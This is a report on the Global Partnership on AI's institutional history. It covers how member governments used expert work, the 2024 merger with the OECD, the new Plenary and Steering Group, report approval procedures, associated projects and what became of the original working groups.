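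This new priority was broad enough to cover disaster response, small companies, intellectual property and SAFE. The experts assigned nine projects to it, more than to any other. They assigned only two to global health, on pandemic models and privacy-enhancing technologies. A theme gave the experts a reason to propose projects but did not guarantee those projects a place in the next Work Plan, and neither global health project appears in the 2024 plan.

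At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, ministers from 29 members adopted another declaration. According to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), the Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar told reporters that members would work together on AI in fields including healthcare and agriculture, and that the benefits should reach the Global South. The Innovation and Commercialization group had been working on agriculture since 2022. Digital Watch's *Global leaders pledge for responsible AI at the 2023 GPAI Summit* describes the declaration under the same four headings as the working groups.

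The experts had already written their project proposals by each summit, which limited what the ministers could change. A new theme could influence the next year's plan only if the experts heard about it in advance or GPAI added projects later.

### How far governments took up the work

At the Paris summit in 2021, President Macron told the experts that governments were counting on their advice, but that "it will then be up to us to decide on collective rules". A year later, the experts worried that too few governments were using their work. In their 2022 report to GPAI, they made closer cooperation with governments their main priority and asked members to adopt projects. Joanna Shields, then chair of the MEG, wrote that members needed to trust the experts and let them contribute at a higher level.

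The same report gives four examples of successful cooperation. The British government was a partner in three, on data institutions, data justice and a shared collection of data for cutting emissions. Singapore was the partner in the fourth, on privacy-enhancing technologies. The list leaves out other government involvement, such as New Zealand's work on social media and the four countries that tested the portal for small companies, but few governments were active even counting these. The experts wanted "a wider set of Member Governments" to take part in 2023.

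It is harder to tell whether governments changed any policies as a result. The experts reported each project's "impact", which they defined as what the project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN goals. By this definition, a report could have an impact even if no government used it. For example, the entry on data justice lists guides, primers and a video as achievements, and mentions a campaign planned for early 2023 to discuss with members how to carry out the recommendations.

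Governments responded to the call for closer contact by taking part in the Town Hall and the Montreal workshop. They were slower to commit money, and as of November 2023 no government had adopted any of the five projects from the workshop.

In GPAI's 2023 report, Martinez made a stronger claim about the experts' influence. She wrote that they had 18 solutions in progress for the G7's ten areas of concern about advanced AI, and that governments had included some of their work in "Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not name the orders, directives or projects.

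## How the merger with the OECD changed who sets the work

While the experts were preparing their projects for 2024, the members could not agree on a home for GPAI's secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. In its concept note on the merger, GPAI (2024) reports that members negotiated over a new memorandum during 2023 but that the talks "did not conclude successfully". It does not explain why. The members then extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

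At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, both Councils welcomed a proposal for a small working group of members to find a lasting solution. Eighteen governments joined at first, and the group met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's own work on AI and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the merger the same day.

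Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* traces the problem to GPAI's original design. Canada and France welcomed the OECD's legal and administrative convenience, but they wanted an independent institution that they led. They gave the centres in Montreal and Paris oversight of the working groups. If this account is right, a secretariat outside the OECD would have brought GPAI closer to what its founders wanted, but the members decided against it.

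On 4 June the Executive Council approved the proposal on condition that the secretariat clarify the role of the Expert Support Centres. One member then asked for clearer wording on the equal treatment of members and on control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June and sent it to the ministers, who had until 28 June to comment, with silence counted as approval. The deadline was short because the usual two weeks for objections would have run past the end of the hosting arrangement.

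GPAI announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. The concept note became an annex to the summit's declaration, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

### The new governing bodies

The integrated partnership began with 44 member countries and the EU. The OECD lists the countries as all of its own members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore.

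Every member has a seat in the Plenary, which took over most of the old Councils' powers. It endorses the programme of work and budget, admits new members and approves reports. It meets at least twice a year and decides by consensus. A single government can therefore block the programme, whereas it previously took ten to block a Work Plan.

A Steering Group meets about once a month to prepare the Plenary's decisions, but makes none itself. For the rest of 2024 it consisted of 15 countries and the EU, the three Expert Support Centres, the co-chairs of the expert groups, and representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. The governments came from GPAI's old Steering Committee and from the bureau of the OECD's working party on AI governance. France was in neither, so its government had no seat, although its Expert Support Centre did.

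Everyone in the Steering Group can propose projects. But the experts lost the votes they had held on the old Steering Committee, where they could block a Work Plan. In return, the co-chairs of the expert groups now sit as observers in the Plenary, where the governments meet. Experts had attended the old Councils only by invitation.

The ministers still meet, now as the Council. They give the programme "high-level direction" and endorse the Plenary's decisions. The concept note contains no procedure for ministers to approve yearly themes or for anyone to approve a working group's mandate.

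Although the partnership follows OECD rules, the concept note promises countries outside the OECD an equal footing in all its discussions and decisions. The OECD was also arranging for their nationals to become eligible for jobs in the Secretariat. The budget is a partial exception to this equal footing. The Plenary approves GPAI's budget, which then becomes part of the overall OECD budget. India, which is not an OECD member, can therefore block the GPAI budget but has no say in adopting the overall one.

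### The merged expert community

The concept note combined the MEG and its four working groups with the OECD Network of Experts on AI, known as ONE AI, which had six groups:

- AI data and privacy;
- the AI index;
- AI risk and accountability;
- AI futures;
- AI incidents;
- compute and climate.

GPAI's Data Governance group, for example, clearly overlapped with work on data and privacy. The Secretariat, in consultation with the Steering Group, was to look for gaps and duplication and adjust the groups where necessary. The concept note contains no clearer rule for creating or closing groups, a power that had belonged to the Executive Council.

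ONE AI had given its experts much less control than GPAI had given its own. Under the OECD's terms of reference for the network, the Secretariat coordinates each group and nominates its co-chairs, who help the Secretariat set the group's direction. The experts advise and take no official decisions. They usually meet by video for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. If they cannot agree, the Secretariat may still use their discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

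The merged partnership handles reports much more like ONE AI than the old GPAI. It also recruits experts differently. Member governments nominate them and the Secretariat can invite others, but the concept note does not mention self-nomination. The note also removes the three-year limit on experts' terms. By 2026, according to the OECD, the community had more than 500 experts, about three times the maximum the old rules allowed in 2023.

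### How a document becomes a GPAI report

Under the concept note, a report goes through five steps:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with the programme of work.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The Secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments on the document, or approves and declassifies it. (Declassifying is the OECD's term for releasing an internal document to the public.)
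5. The report appears on GPAI's webpage with the logos of both GPAI and the OECD.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) shows most of this process. The paper compares existing definitions of AI agents (systems that can act towards a goal with some autonomy) and of "agentic AI" (usually several agents working together). According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, two OECD officials, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, prepared the paper. Delegates discussed it at the fourth Plenary in November 2025, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject. Sixteen governments then commented, including Saudi Arabia, which was not yet a member, as did business and civil society bodies.

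The OECD published the paper on 13 February 2026 with a GPAI document code that marks it as final. PPC Land gives no date for the formal approval. Delegates may have approved it at the November meeting or later in writing, which the concept note also allows.

PPC Land's account mentions none of the four original working groups. It names Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi among the contributors. Both co-chair the AI futures group, according to the OECD's (2025) summary of that group's sixth meeting.

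### Projects outside the programme of work

Experts can still run a project without the Plenary's approval. An annex to the concept note allows them to work outside the official programme under an "affiliated brand", with its own logo and colours so that readers can distinguish the results from approved GPAI reports. The experts inform the members through the Secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects.

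The annex does not specify what happens if a member objects. Members are only asked for comments, so the project's organisers may be free to decide how much weight to give an objection.

This arrangement was probably a compromise. The Executive Council had insisted on clarifying the role of the Expert Support Centres before it approved the merger, and the annex let the centres continue the kind of work they had supported since 2020. The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) also said that the centres would keep "an active role" in shaping the new partnership's work.

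The centres have since become the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, and their projects are called GPAI Associated Projects. According to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, the centres are supporting nine projects in 2026, and several continue work by the old working groups. Scaling Responsible AI Solutions, which pairs teams developing AI systems with expert mentors, was on the Responsible AI group's list for 2024. A project on sharing government data closely resembles one by the Data Governance group. A network of student communities began in 2021 under the Future of Work group and now connects students on three continents.

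Two of the nine are new, from an innovation workshop in Tokyo. One is to develop datasets and models for more languages and cultures. The other is Living Labs for Impact. The Future of Work group used a similar name, but the platform planned here is for sharing good practices in using and governing AI, not mainly for letting workers try it out.

### Who plans the projects and approves the results

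The centres organise much of their work through projects, as GPAI's groups had done since 2021. The merger changed who planned the projects and who approved the results.

| | 2022 rules | Programme of work since 2024 | Associated Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing work | Working groups | Anyone in the Steering Group | Experts and centres |
| Approving the plan | Executive Council, by a two-thirds majority | Plenary, by consensus | No approval, but members can comment |
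| Writing the results | The project's experts | Secretariat, in consultation with experts | Experts and centres |
| Approving the results | Project leads | Plenary, by consensus | No Plenary approval |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, with a baseline from Canada and France | The partnership's budget, plus voluntary contributions | National funding for the centres and outside support |

Suppose a group of experts recommended that governments force social media companies to open their internal experiments to researchers. Before the merger, the project leads could publish that recommendation even if several governments disliked it. Under the new programme, a single government could hold up a report containing it until the Secretariat softened the wording. The experts could publish the recommendation through an Associated Project instead, but they would have to find the money and could not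 present it as the members' view.

### The case for the merger and the cost to the experts

The main argument for the merger was efficiency. GPAI and the OECD had overlapping expert groups and many of the same members, and GPAI expected a single Secretariat to reduce duplication and administrative work. Members had been paying EUR 54,000 a year towards GPAI's secretariat. The concept note proposed an annual fee of EUR 20,000, to be paid only by members that did not already contribute to the OECD's core budget.

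The lower fee is weak evidence of savings because much of the cost moved to another budget. The new Secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute. The six members outside the OECD would together pay EUR 120,000 a year, little more than two members together had paid before. The concept note does not give the merged Secretariat's total cost. The change did make membership much cheaper for countries outside the OECD, which GPAI wanted to attract.

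The merger also offered a way to address the experts' 2022 complaint that too few governments used their work, because governments will find it harder to ignore a report they have commented on and approved.

The case against the new arrangement is less well documented. The June 2024 changes to the concept note suggest that some governments were concerned about the centres' role, but GPAI has recorded no objections from the experts. They had an obvious reason to object, since they gave up the final say over reports in the official programme. The annex protects their independence only in projects that can attract other funding, so it is most useful to experts whose subjects interest the governments of Canada, France and Japan.

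### The programme in 2025 and 2026

According to DeMello's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, the first Plenary took place in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2024. The Council met in Belgrade that December and adopted a declaration. The fourth Plenary took place in November 2025, so if the Paris meeting counts as the first, members met three more times within about a year, more often than the concept note required.

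The ministers have been less active. Under the concept note, they were expected to meet each year and adopt a statement or declaration, but the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists none after Belgrade. The Council's meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the sidelines of India's AI Impact Summit, resulted in a summary by its co-chairs, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea.

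In that summary, GPAI (2026) lists the projects that ministers and heads of delegation named as priorities:

- better data on national AI policies, computing capacity and investment;
- wider use of the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI;
- further analysis of agentic AI and other new developments;
- more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue for trustworthy AI;
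- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- the effects of AI on agriculture and other sectors.

It is hard to tell how far the ministers chose these subjects. They named them after the Secretariat had briefed them on its current activities, and on at least two subjects they were supporting existing work. The OECD had published its paper on agentic AI a week earlier. *From dialogue to delivery*, by OECD staff, explains that the OECD had also been holding workshops on the toolkit in Bangkok since 2025. Agriculture is the clearest link to the old groups, since the Innovation and Commercialization group had a farming project from 2022.

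The ministers also welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members, bringing the total to 46 countries and the EU. Applicants must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that they actively promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. The Plenary, not the Council, decides whether to admit them.

Later in 2026 the OECD released the first version of the toolkit under GPAI, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. The toolkit helps officials identify priorities and search for policy examples from other countries. In September the OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) followed up the earlier paper with interviews about how organisations develop, use and govern these systems.

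### What became of the four groups

The four working groups seem to have stopped operating in their old form without anyone formally closing them. According to the concept note, the expert groups were expected to resume their meetings in September 2024. The OECD still describes the expert community as organised into working groups that match the programme of work, but it does not say that the original four are among them.

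In November 2026, the OECD's website still linked to all four working groups, next to subjects from the OECD's own expert groups. The working groups' pages are mostly archives. The *Working Group on Responsible AI* page lists projects from the 2024 Work Plan "under the previous governance of GPAI", and its latest reports date from November 2024. The *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* page lists four "current projects", all from that plan, and no report later than 2024.

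The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* page includes two newer reports, from March and June 2025, both from the SAFE project on generative AI. They appeared after the merger but followed the old rules. According to a disclaimer on the page, experts planned the archived reports before the merger, so the members did not approve them and they should not be taken as the members' position.

At least one of the OECD's groups continued. The AI futures group held its sixth meeting in Paris the day after the first Plenary ended, and the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page links to a summary of its seventh.

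The partnership also brings experts together on individual subjects. It has planned a 90-minute workshop for 8 December 2026 on AI assurance, meaning ways of testing and certifying that AI systems are safe and reliable. According to the OECD's *GPAI expert workshop on AI assurance*, an OECD official will moderate the workshop, which is open to the whole expert community and to government delegates.
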